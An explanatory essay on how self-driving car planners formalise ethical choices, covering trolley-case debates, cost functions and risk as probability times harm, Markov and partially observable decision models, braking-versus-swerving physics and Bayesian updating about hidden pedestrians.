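# Ethical decision-making in self-driving cars: how formal models handle dilemmas, rules and uncertainty

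## The decision a self-driving car has to make

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation by levels. The term "self-driving" properly applies to the top two, Levels 4 and 5, at which the vehicle can perform all driving tasks without human intervention (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had extended its driverless service to 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

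A self-driving car's software updates its path and speed at short intervals, and each choice shifts a little risk from some people to others. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room drives closer to oncoming traffic. Human drivers make these trade-offs by habit, but a car's makers have to decide them in advance or train a model to make them. Researchers have tried to formalize the ethics of these choices as ranked rules, comparisons of expected harm, and formulas for sharing risk. Nearly all of this work uses research prototypes run in simulation, so it is poor evidence of what commercial cars do.

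Researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the self-driving car whose decision they are modelling. A road user is anyone in traffic, whether in a vehicle, on a bicycle or on foot. A vulnerable road user is one without a vehicle body to protect them, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

### The trolley and the tunnel

The best-known example of a forced choice between lives comes from Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A runaway tram is heading for five workmen on a narrow track. The driver's only alternative is to steer it onto a second track, where there is one workman, and anyone on the track it takes will die. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer for the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. One death would spare five in this case too, yet most people are appalled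 by it. Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty to help is weaker than the duty not to injure.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tested this explanation on a bystander. The trolley's driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley from five workmen towards one. Throwing the switch would kill one person, while doing nothing would only let five die, so on Foot's account he should leave it alone. Thomson thought he may throw it, although a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others who need organs. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the puzzle of why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not.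 She later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, but *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this later view is mistaken.

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, applied the problem to self-driving cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his example, an autonomous car is fast approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He argued that the choice resembles a patient's decision about end-of-life treatment, and that designers have no more authority than doctors to impose their own answer on the person whose life is at stake.

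These stories fix the outcomes in advance. Foot herself remarked that in real life it "would hardly ever be certain" that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. A car on a real street can only estimate how likely each outcome is. It has to rank uncertain outcomes on every trip, though specialists dispute how often it will meet a true dilemma, where every option is expected to harm someone.

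### How the car picks a trajectory

Engineers usually describe the software as a chain of stages. Waymo's car carries a detailed map of the area and compares it with what the sensors register. Cameras pick out traffic lights and construction zones, lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar supplies the distance and speed of objects even in rain, fog or snow. The sensors overlap on purpose, so that lidar and radar can fill in where weather or dirt limits a camera's view, according to Waymo (2026). A perception stage turns the sensor data into a list of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs. A prediction stage works out the many paths that each road user might take next. A planning stage then determines what the car will do, and a control stage converts the plan into steering angles and speeds.

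Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into three levels. Route planning finds the way to the destination. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as following, yielding or changing lane. Trajectory planning works out the exact movement, and most of the ethics sits here. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point of it; the planner is the software that generates possible trajectories and selects one; and the planning horizon is the number of seconds it looks ahead. Hu and colleagues write the problem like this:

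$$\min_{u}\ \Big[\,J_N(x_N)+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} J_k(x_k,u_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad \underline{x}\le x_k\le\overline{x},\quad \underline{u}\le u_k\le\overline{u},\quad x_k\in\Omega_{\text{free}}$$

The horizon has *N* steps. At step *k*, the vehicle has a state *x* (its position and speed, for example) and receives a command *u* (acceleration and steering). The cost function *J* gives each trajectory a score, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest score. Everything after "subject to" is a constraint that the trajectory must meet. The function *f* makes the car follow the laws of motion, the upper and lower bounds keep it within the limits of its engine, brakes and steering, and the last condition keeps it in collision-free space. *Closing the Loop* (2025), a study of how prediction models serve planners, adds that traffic rules can also be constraints.

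A constraint is hard if no trajectory may break it, and soft if breaking it only adds a penalty. A hard ban on crossing a solid line rules out every trajectory that crosses it, even one that would avoid a person lying in the lane. If the ban is soft, the car may cross the line, but someone has to decide how large the penalty for crossing should be.

Many planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories and compare them instead of solving the formula directly. The planner in *RACP* (2024), for example, samples trajectories that hold the current speed, accelerate, yield, keep the lane, change lane or nudge sideways. It discards those that the car could not drive or that would hit something, then selects the best-scoring one from the rest. *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) describes the collision check in detail. The planner compares the car's position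 0.1 seconds into a trajectory with the predicted position of every obstacle at that moment, and does the same at each later sample. It discards the trajectory if it finds any overlap.

The planner then chooses the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) distinguish three goals in a typical cost function, namely mobility, safety and comfort. Higher speeds improve mobility but reduce safety, so whoever sets the weights on these two terms is deciding how much danger to accept for a quicker trip. That is an ethical decision, though the person making it may not realise it.

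In the trolley debate, Thomson observed that the driver who kills the five does so by sitting there and doing nothing. A planner of this kind cannot do nothing, because it scores staying on course like any other candidate. The difference between killing and letting die affects the result only if a designer writes it in.

Commercial systems now learn much of this chain from data. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which a trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a learned model predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories, which a separate onboard layer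 verifies. It gives no formula for weighing one person's risk against another's. According to Hu and colleagues, engineers can verify and interpret a planner that follows written rules, but it copes badly with unforeseen situations, while a learned planner adapts better but is much harder to inspect. The ethical weights in a learned planner may therefore exist only implicitly, in the network's parameters. The research models are useful partly because most of them state these weights explicitly, so critics can object to them.

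### Harm, risk and the Markov decision process

The overlap check assumes each prediction is correct and doesn't account for how bad a collision would be. These limitations matter whenever no candidate is perfectly safe, which is most of the time. A car that accepted no risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Geisslinger and colleagues therefore define risk as a product:

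$$R = p \times H$$

Here *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do to one person, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury). The scale omits property damage and, by design, personal traits such as age and gender. One drawback of multiplying *p* by *H* is that a 0.5% chance of harm 1 and a 5% chance of harm 0.1 give the same risk, 0.005, though few people would be indifferent between them.

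Risk in this sense is specific to one person and one trajectory, so a single trajectory has a separate risk for each person nearby. This distinction is easy to miss when a planner minimises "the risk" but counts only its own vehicle's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users. The risk to others generally differed from the risk calculated from the automated vehicle's perspective, and lowering the vehicle's risk may even raise theirs.

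Other people's movements are only one source of uncertainty. The car's own manoeuvre may also turn out differently from the plan. A common way to represent this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice in which the present state is known and the next one is a matter of chance. It has five parts, which de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) fill in for a car in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*:

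- A set of states *S*. Theirs record the ego vehicle's position, direction, speed and steering angle.
- A set of actions *A*. Each of theirs pairs an acceleration with a rate of turning the wheels.
- Transition probabilities *P(s′ | s, a)*, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In their model a typical steering action succeeds with probability 0.8, and the car ends up in each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.1.
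- A reward function *R*, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Theirs depends on progress along the route, with penalties for breaking traffic rules and for coming too close to others.
- A discount factor *γ*, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The value of a state is the best total that the car can expect to collect from there on, and each value depends on the values of the states that may follow. In its standard form the relation reads:

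$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

A computer starts with rough values and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The same transition probabilities can be used to calculate the harm an action might do to one person, by multiplying the harm in each possible next state by the probability of that state and adding the results. De Moura and colleagues call this sum the expected harm of the action, which is the same idea as risk. They use it only when every available action leads to an accident. Otherwise, the ordinary reward function determines what the car does.

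An MDP assumes that the present state is known, which is reasonable for the car's own speed but plainly wrong for a pedestrian's intentions. The car needs a belief about those intentions, which is a set of probabilities for things it cannot observe directly.

### Three families of ethical theory

None of this machinery settles what the car ought to prefer. The proposals draw mainly on three traditions in moral philosophy.

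In deontological theories, whether an act is right depends on rules or duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Kant's version, which Thomson quotes, requires treating humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". In utilitarian theories, it depends on the act's total outcome, with everybody's gains and losses added together. In contractarian theories, it depends on which principles everyone affected could accept, and John Rawls's version leads to a special concern for whoever ends up worst off.

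In a planner, a duty becomes a constraint, the utilitarian total becomes a sum of risks over all road users to minimize, and concern for the worst-off becomes maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These translations are only approximate. A solid line on the road is a convention rather than a Kantian duty, and its moral weight comes mostly from other drivers relying on it. Maximin is also ambiguous. Geisslinger and colleagues measure the worst outcome by the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability, while de Moura and colleagues use the greatest expected harm.

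### The parked van

A self-driving car is travelling along a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. A van is parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it into the car's lane. Another car is coming the other way. The self-driving car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve over the solid line and risk hitting the oncoming car.

Suppose the pedestrian does step out, and the car can't stop in time. A car that follows a rule against crossing solid lines brakes in its lane, whoever is involved. Under the other two approaches, the decision depends on who would be harmed and how badly.

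Suppose the oncoming driver is alone and the self-driving car is empty, as Waymo's cars are for nearly half their miles, according to Hubbard. The driver has a seat belt and an airbag and would be hurt less badly than the pedestrian, who has neither. Swerving would then cause less total harm and produce a better outcome for the worst-off person, so only the rule counts against it.

If the oncoming car carries a family, swerving would injure each of them less than braking would injure the pedestrian, but their combined injuries would be greater. A self-driving car that minimises total harm would then brake, while one that protects whoever would be hurt most would still swerve.

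Alternatively, suppose two pedestrians step out, and the oncoming car is so small and fast that its lone driver would be harmed more than either pedestrian, but less than both combined. Minimising total harm then favours swerving, while the rule and concern for the worst-off both favour braking. With only two manoeuvres available, at least two of the three approaches must agree, but any one of them can disagree with the other two, depending on who is in the street and how fast they are going.

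So far we have assumed that there is a pedestrian, but the car cannot see behind the van. If a pedestrian is unlikely to be there, the expected harm of staying in the lane is smaller, while the oncoming car is in plain view. A sum of risks accounts for this. A maximin rule based on harm alone does not, so a pedestrian who would die counts in full even if there is almost certainly nobody behind the van. Geisslinger and colleagues discount their maximin term for this reason. The rule about the solid line does not depend on the probability either, but that matters less here because, if nobody steps out, braking has only delayed the car by a few seconds, while swerving has endangered an oncoming driver for no benefit.

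## How far trolley dilemmas match real driving

The parked van example became a dilemma only once we supposed that a pedestrian steps out and the car can't stop in time. Critics of trolley cases think such suppositions remove most of what makes driving decisions hard. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case by four conditions: the car must choose one of two actions, it knows the consequences of each, each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and the car cannot satisfy all of their interests. The critics mostly object to the first two conditions, and they also say the cases leave out how the car got into the situation.

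### Certain outcomes, two options and no history

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids imagined a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can stay on course, or swerve onto the pavement and kill an elderly pedestrian. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, points out that they almost immediately make these outcomes uncertain. If the car swerves, the passengers are only "likely" to survive, and the pedestrian will "most likely" be killed. This matters because Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

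Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives an example that includes uncertainty. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus corrects its course but otherwise leads to a severe off-centre collision. Goodall compares the options by expected harm, including property damage, injuries and deaths.

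Suppose the three crashes have severities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Squeezing past is then better than the head-on crash only if the bus has more than a one in three chance of correcting its course. A trolley case would fix that chance at zero or one, so there would be no need to calculate a threshold. Considering only three options is also a simplification, since the car could brake a little harder or pass a little closer to the edge.

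Trolley cases also leave out who caused the danger. It may matter that the bus driver strayed across the line, or that a manufacturer has special obligations to its own passengers. How the car was driving earlier matters too. If it had slowed down before reaching the parked van, it might have been able to stop. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argues that dilemmas are unlikely at speeds low enough for a car to make a meaningful decision, and that at speeds high enough to create a dilemma, the car is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Keeling reports this argument and contrasts these dilemmas with ordinary ones, such as how hard to brake when approaching a crossing where a pedestrian may step out.

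Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, lists eight differences that critics have raised between trolley dilemmas and self-driving cars, several of which concern the decision-maker. Thomson's bystander decides alone, in a split second and at no personal risk, whereas engineers, lawyers and politicians decide how a self-driving car will behave long before a dilemma arises, and their decision applies wherever the same situation occurs. It seems to me that these differences are more a reason to hold the designers to a higher standard than a reason to ignore dilemmas.

 

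The law makes allowances for a driver who panics, as Davnall notes, but designers have had years to think.

Two further criticisms concern how the focus on trolley cases affects research. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to machine-learning researchers using dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically. A benchmark needs a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about the answers to trolley cases. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the fixation on these cases distracts experts from more morally important design choices in the mathematics of how the car learns and decides.

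### Braking in a straight line

Most trolley dilemmas about cars leave out braking. Davnall includes it, and considers a well-maintained car that will hit one non-vehicle if it brakes in a straight line and a different one if it swerves while braking. Davnall concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line.

The argument starts from the tyres, which are the car's only means of changing its motion. A tyre grips better when it rolls than when it slides, and there is a limit to the force it can take before it starts to slide. Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering both draw on. In a common simplification, the two accelerations obey

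$$a_{\text{brake}}^2+a_{\text{steer}}^2\le a_{\max}^2$$

A car that uses 60% of its grip for steering can use at most 80% of it for braking. If it swerves, it either hits something at a higher speed than necessary or exceeds its tyres' grip and skids.

Higher impact speeds and skidding are both dangerous. According to research that Davnall cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants less well. In a 30 mph collision, a driver's risk of death is 3% if the impact is frontal and 25% if another vehicle hits the side of the car.

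To justify a swerve, the car would have to determine that the resulting collision would be much less bad than the one ahead, and Davnall doubts that it could. Its sensors view a crowd from the side and may miss the people at the back. Children who have run into the road may leap back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve. Even with one pedestrian and an empty verge, the car would need to confirm that the road grips evenly and that the grass hides no ditch. Braking in a straight line requires none of this information and is what other road users expect.

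However, Davnall also describes straight-line braking as giving the lowest impact speed of any option, which is only reliably true when the obstacles are equally far away. Let the first obstacle be at distance *d*₁ and the second, on the path of the swerve, at distance *d*₂. Suppose that a swerving car spends all its grip on steering until it has passed the first obstacle, and all of it on braking after that. From a starting speed *v*₀, with maximum deceleration *a*, the impact speeds are

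$$v_{\text{straight}}^2=v_0^2-2a\,d_1,\qquad v_{\text{swerve}}^2=v_0^2-2a\,(d_2-d_1)$$

Swerving gives the lower impact speed whenever the second obstacle is more than twice as far away as the first. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead and the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them at about 21 km/h. Ten metres is just enough for the car to move 2 metres sideways. If it swerves and then brakes, it hits a second person 15 metres from where it started at about 38 km/h. If the second person is 21 metres away, the impact speed falls to about 15 km/h. These figures leave out reaction time, the grip needed to straighten the car and the danger of a skid, so the case for swerving is weaker than this example makes it look.

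Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car travels forward as it shifts sideways by a given amount grows only in proportion to speed. At 108 km/h, the same car needs 56 metres to stop but only about 21 metres to shift 2 metres sideways. This helps explain why Goodall thinks that braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone at highway speeds. But Davnall's worry about losing control is also greatest at those speeds, and the formulas above don't show which consideration matters more.

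Davnall's firm conclusion does not extend to collisions with other vehicles. Braking does little to soften a head-on crash with a moving truck, so a car with enough room and a low kerb beside it might do better to mount the pavement and then stop. In another example, a loose tarpaulin blows into the lane while a large truck follows too closely. The car would do best to brake gently and drive into the tarpaulin, if it can identify the object. The main argument also does not cover the case of the parked van, because swerving there means meeting an oncoming car.

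### How often a car has a real choice

Engineers in the industry tend to regard trolley dilemmas as a distraction. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'" (quoted by Davnall). David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth and says that, in theory, a self-driving car could not get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an August article in the French motoring magazine Caradisiac. The magazine's own summary appears to question this claim, adding "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

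Twohig's claim is too strong if taken literally. Goodall imagines a self-driving car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid being hit. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every path open to the vehicle ends in a collision. A planner can try to stay out of such states, but only by making assumptions about how other people will behave, and people sometimes do the unexpected. However, the car at the red light has almost nothing to choose between, so the example shows that some collisions are unavoidable but not that cars will face dilemmas.

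Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that manufacturers also say they program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. The article correctly replies that a car in an unavoidable collision will still behave in some way, even if its rules never mention the situation. How much this matters depends on how often such collisions occur.

Neither Davnall nor Keeling cites any count of collisions in which a car could have chosen whom to hit. General crash statistics give only a rough upper limit on how often such collisions happen, and don't show how much rarer they are than crashes in general. In the American figures for 2009 that Goodall uses, one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven, and one in a crash of any kind for every 160,000 miles. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100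 million vehicle miles for 2024, or about one per 84 million.

### What simplified cases can show

Keeling's defence of trolley cases works even if they never happen. The ideal gas law helps to predict how real gases behave, even though it falsely assumes that their particles take up no space and collide with perfect elasticity. Similarly, trolley cases leave out most of the detail so that we can find out which facts make an act right or wrong. If a fact matters in a trolley case, we have some reason to think it matters on the road.

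One of Keeling's examples tests the idea that a self-driving car need only avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the crowd. A car designed only to minimise harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. A planner accounts for that difference only if a designer writes it in.

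Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van; in another, nobody is there. It chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u\big(a(\omega_i)\big)$$

Here *cr* is the car's degree of belief that it is in world *ω*ᵢ, and *u* is the moral value of the action's outcome in that world. Trolley cases don't help with *cr*, but Keeling argues that they do help with *u*, and that calculating expected utility is pointless before deciding what utility is.

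This reply works only if the value of outcomes can be separated from the ethics of risk, which Davnall denies. Davnall borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk that a worker will die, but a city that builds one is not choosing to trade a life for entertainment. The hard question is how much to spend on safety, and nobody can answer it by comparing a certain death with a certain number of football matches. Keeling could reply that his outcomes are broad enough to include the fact that someone was exposed to a risk. But we cannot work out how much weight that fact deserves from a case in which every outcome is certain, so at least part of *u* has to come from somewhere else.

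Königs agrees that trolley cases are not irrelevant just because trolleys differ from cars, and that a good explanation of our intuitions about them would be useful, but he doubts that there is one. Most people would divert a trolley to save five but would not push a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, and Königs thinks that these reactions most plausibly do not reflect a moral difference. He concludes that we should distrust our intuitions about particular crashes and rely on more general principles. If he is right, the motorcyclist example is weaker evidence than Keeling supposes, because it relies on our intuition about a particular crash.

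Keeling himself rejects one common use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted action. He accepts that these fail, because a real car will not know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and because engineers increasingly build driving systems from neural networks that do not follow explicit rules of this kind. He would instead use the cases to inform the people who design the car.

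### The statistical trolley

The most practical reply is that similar dilemmas arise in routine driving, not only in emergencies. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, whose Moral Machine survey collected public opinion on crash dilemmas, give an example in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020). A self-driving car is in a middle lane with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Moving away from the cyclist brings the car closer to the truck and shifts some of the risk from the cyclist to the car's own passengers. The difference on any one trip is tiny and nobody is likely to get hurt, but a fleet makes the same choice many times, and the small differences add up to deaths.

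Suppose a car passes between a cyclist and a truck. If it stays in the centre of its lane, it has a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a one in 200 million chance of killing its passenger. Over a billion such trips, about ten cyclists and five passengers will die. If moving slightly towards the truck halves the first risk and doubles the second, we should expect five cyclists and ten passengers to die instead. The total is still 15, but the lane position determines which group bears most of the deaths, even though no car ever has to choose between two people.

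Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan observe in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that everyone agrees autonomous cars should save lives, but this leaves open whose lives. Awad and colleagues, a group that includes all three, illustrate this with two programs. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B would reduce it to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but Program A cuts passenger deaths by about four-fifths and cyclist deaths by three-quarters, whereas Program B saves nearly all the passengers and only one cyclist. A cost function that only counts deaths gives both programs the same score, which is one reason researchers have looked for formulas that share risk fairly.

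*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* similarly argues that ethicists and engineers each neglect one of the two factors in risk. Ethicists who study unavoidable collisions set the probability of a crash to one and discuss only its severity, while engineers concentrate on reducing the probability. Severity depends partly on how many people are in each vehicle, and connected cars could one day share that number. A planner would then have to decide whether to give a fuller car more room, even if that means passing closer to a cyclist.

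Davnall's advice to brake doesn't help here, because there is no emergency. It is still a sensible default for a car that is about to hit something and has little information about the alternatives, at least when no other vehicle is involved. The critics are right that a list of answers to trolley cases would be useless as a driving program, but defenders can still use the cases to test the values in a cost function. If a planner would run down Keeling's motorcyclist, or rates Programs A and B equally, its designers should be able to explain why. The statistical trolley problem withstands the criticism best, because it arises whenever a car has to choose its position in the lane, not only when a collision is unavoidable.

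## Representing what the car knows about other road users

The example of the car between a cyclist and a truck assumed that the car knew what was on either side of it and how likely it was to hit each one. In practice, a car has to estimate both from sensor data. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, trace the uncertainty in a collision probability to the sensors, the perception software and the prediction software.

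### What the car does not know

Sensor readings contain noise, every sensor has a limited range, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. Even when the sensors pick something up, the perception software may misjudge what or where it is. The software may also misjudge the car's position on the map, which puts everything else in the wrong place relative to the lanes.

Intentions are even harder to determine. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a bus, and a sharper camera image will not always show which. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that even the best possible model could not predict other road users exactly, because human behaviour is partly random.

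The car's sensors can't detect some facts that matter morally. In the parked van example, the choice between braking and swerving depended on whether the oncoming driver was alone or had a family in the car. Geisslinger and colleagues treat the number of people in another vehicle as unknown, along with where they are sitting and whether they have seat belts or airbags. The model of de Moura and colleagues leaves out passenger numbers, so it counts a full car as one road user. A planner could use the average number of occupants, but it would then treat every oncoming car alike.

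### Bell curves and imagined pedestrians

Perception software can represent uncertainty about an object's type as probabilities, such as 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.3 for a cyclist and 0.1 for a pedestrian. The planner can use all of these numbers or only the most probable label.

For doubt about where someone will go, a common method is to predict a path and put a normal distribution, or bell curve, around each point on it. Geisslinger uses a neural network that takes up to two seconds of a vehicle's past positions, the past positions of its neighbours and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, the network gives an expected position, a standard deviation in each direction and the correlation between the two. These define a probability density *f*. The collision probability at that moment is roughly the part of the distribution that falls within the area the ego vehicle will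 occupy:

$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\!\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

The limits of the integrals are the edges of the ego vehicle. Geisslinger also adds distributions for the front and rear of the other vehicle to account for its length.

The width of the bell curve can greatly affect the estimated risk. Suppose the car predicts that a cyclist will be 1.5 metres from its side when the two are level. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the chance that the cyclist will be in the car's way is about 0.1%. If it is one metre, the chance is about 7%. A planner that accounts for uncertainty in the prediction will therefore give an unpredictable cyclist more room.

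Geisslinger acknowledges that this model covers only the uncertainty in prediction, not errors in detecting and locating people. The bell curve also spreads into places where no vehicle could drive. This leaves too little probability on the road, so the model underestimates the chance of a collision. A bell curve also has only one peak. If a pedestrian will either wait at the kerb or walk right across, a single curve may peak in between, where they are unlikely to stop. Using a separate curve for each intention, weighted by its probability, avoids this problem.

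Planners also have to allow for people who might be there but whom the car has never seen, and the methods above don't help with this. Geisslinger and colleagues propose assigning a slightly higher collision probability to trajectories that pass close to a hidden area. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) represents hidden road users as a set of possible states. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) generates hidden traffic that is plausible but difficult for the car, and trains a model to turn this traffic into a risk map for the planner. Other planners assume that a hidden road user will do the worst it could.

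A car can also lose track of someone it has already seen. In *BeyondSight*, Papais et al. (2026) show an example in which an existing system, SparseDrive, lost track of a road user who had disappeared behind another vehicle, then planned a path that crossed the one the road user later took. Their own system kept a hypothesis about the hidden road user and left more space. They tested it on 600 samples with hidden road users close to the car's planned path, and concluded that such memory is most useful when the hidden road user still matters to the plan.

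### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines these kinds of uncertainty in a single model of choice. It is an MDP in which the car cannot observe the state directly. It has two extra parts: a set of possible observations, and the probability of each observation in each state. The car keeps a belief *b*, which gives every state a probability. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it calculates a new belief:

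$$b'(s')=\eta\,P(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the situation has changed since the last step. The term before it gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and *η* scales the results so they add up to one.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, use a POMDP for a pedestrian who may be behind an obstacle such as a bus. They represent the car's belief with "particles", each a weighted guess about whether there is a pedestrian and, if so, where they are and how they are moving.

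In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. Chen and colleagues' planner scores each candidate action partly on the information it is likely to provide, and in simulation it steers to see further round the obstacle. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) describes earlier planners with similar aims, including one that takes account of what the car will be able to see later. But a car that moves towards the middle of the road to see behind the parked van also gets closer to the oncoming car, so gaining information may put someone else at risk.

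An exact solution to a POMDP gives the best action for each of the infinitely many beliefs the car might hold. Considering only the beliefs the car could reach from its present one doesn't help much. De Moura and colleagues' model has 15 actions. If each could lead to just two observations, pedestrian or no pedestrian, there would be 30 possible continuations after one step and more than 24 million after five. After 20 steps, which is two seconds at ten decisions per second, there would be about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

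Planners therefore use approximations. De Moura and colleagues review some that handle only one manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and others that sample the most likely futures or learn a policy by trial and error. They themselves use an ordinary MDP, which avoids the problem by treating the positions of other road users as known and taking predictions of their behaviour from outside the model.

Chen and colleagues test 100 candidate action sequences against 100 particles, which takes about 18 milliseconds on a graphics card. With 400 sequences and 500 particles it takes 89 milliseconds, just within the 100-millisecond limit for making ten decisions per second. They acknowledge that their method gives no absolute guarantee of safety. For example, a sample of 100 equally weighted particles will usually miss a possibility with a probability of one in a thousand. To compensate, their planner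 makes some particles behave abnormally, such as by surging forward or freezing. Raising the share of abnormal particles from zero to 80% reduced collisions in simulation from 9.5% of runs to 2.3%.

### Updating a belief at the parked van

Suppose that someone steps out from behind a parked van 2% of the time. As the self-driving car approaches, its camera picks up what looks like a pair of feet underneath. This cue appears 90% of the time when someone is about to step out, and 5% of the time when nobody is. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability that someone will step out is now

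$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.05}=\frac{0.018}{0.067}\approx0.27$$

The probability is low even though the cue is reliable, because most of its appearances are false alarms. Out of 1,000 vans, only 20 have someone about to step out, and the cue appears at 18 of them. It also appears at 49 of the other 980.

Suppose the oncoming car then slows down, perhaps because its driver can see behind the van. If this is twice as likely when someone is about to step out as when no one is, the odds double from 18:49 to 36:49, and the probability rises to about 0.42. The right response at that probability depends on the harm each manoeuvre might cause.

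The second step assumes that the two cues are independent, given whether someone is about to step out. Another image of the same feet would add very little because it would largely repeat the first. A camera takes many images a second, so a car that treated each one as new evidence would soon assign a probability close to 1 that someone is about to step out, even though the "feet" might be a shadow.

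The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability. If people step out from behind only 0.2% of vans, the first cue raises the probability to just 3.5%. If the starting probability is zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

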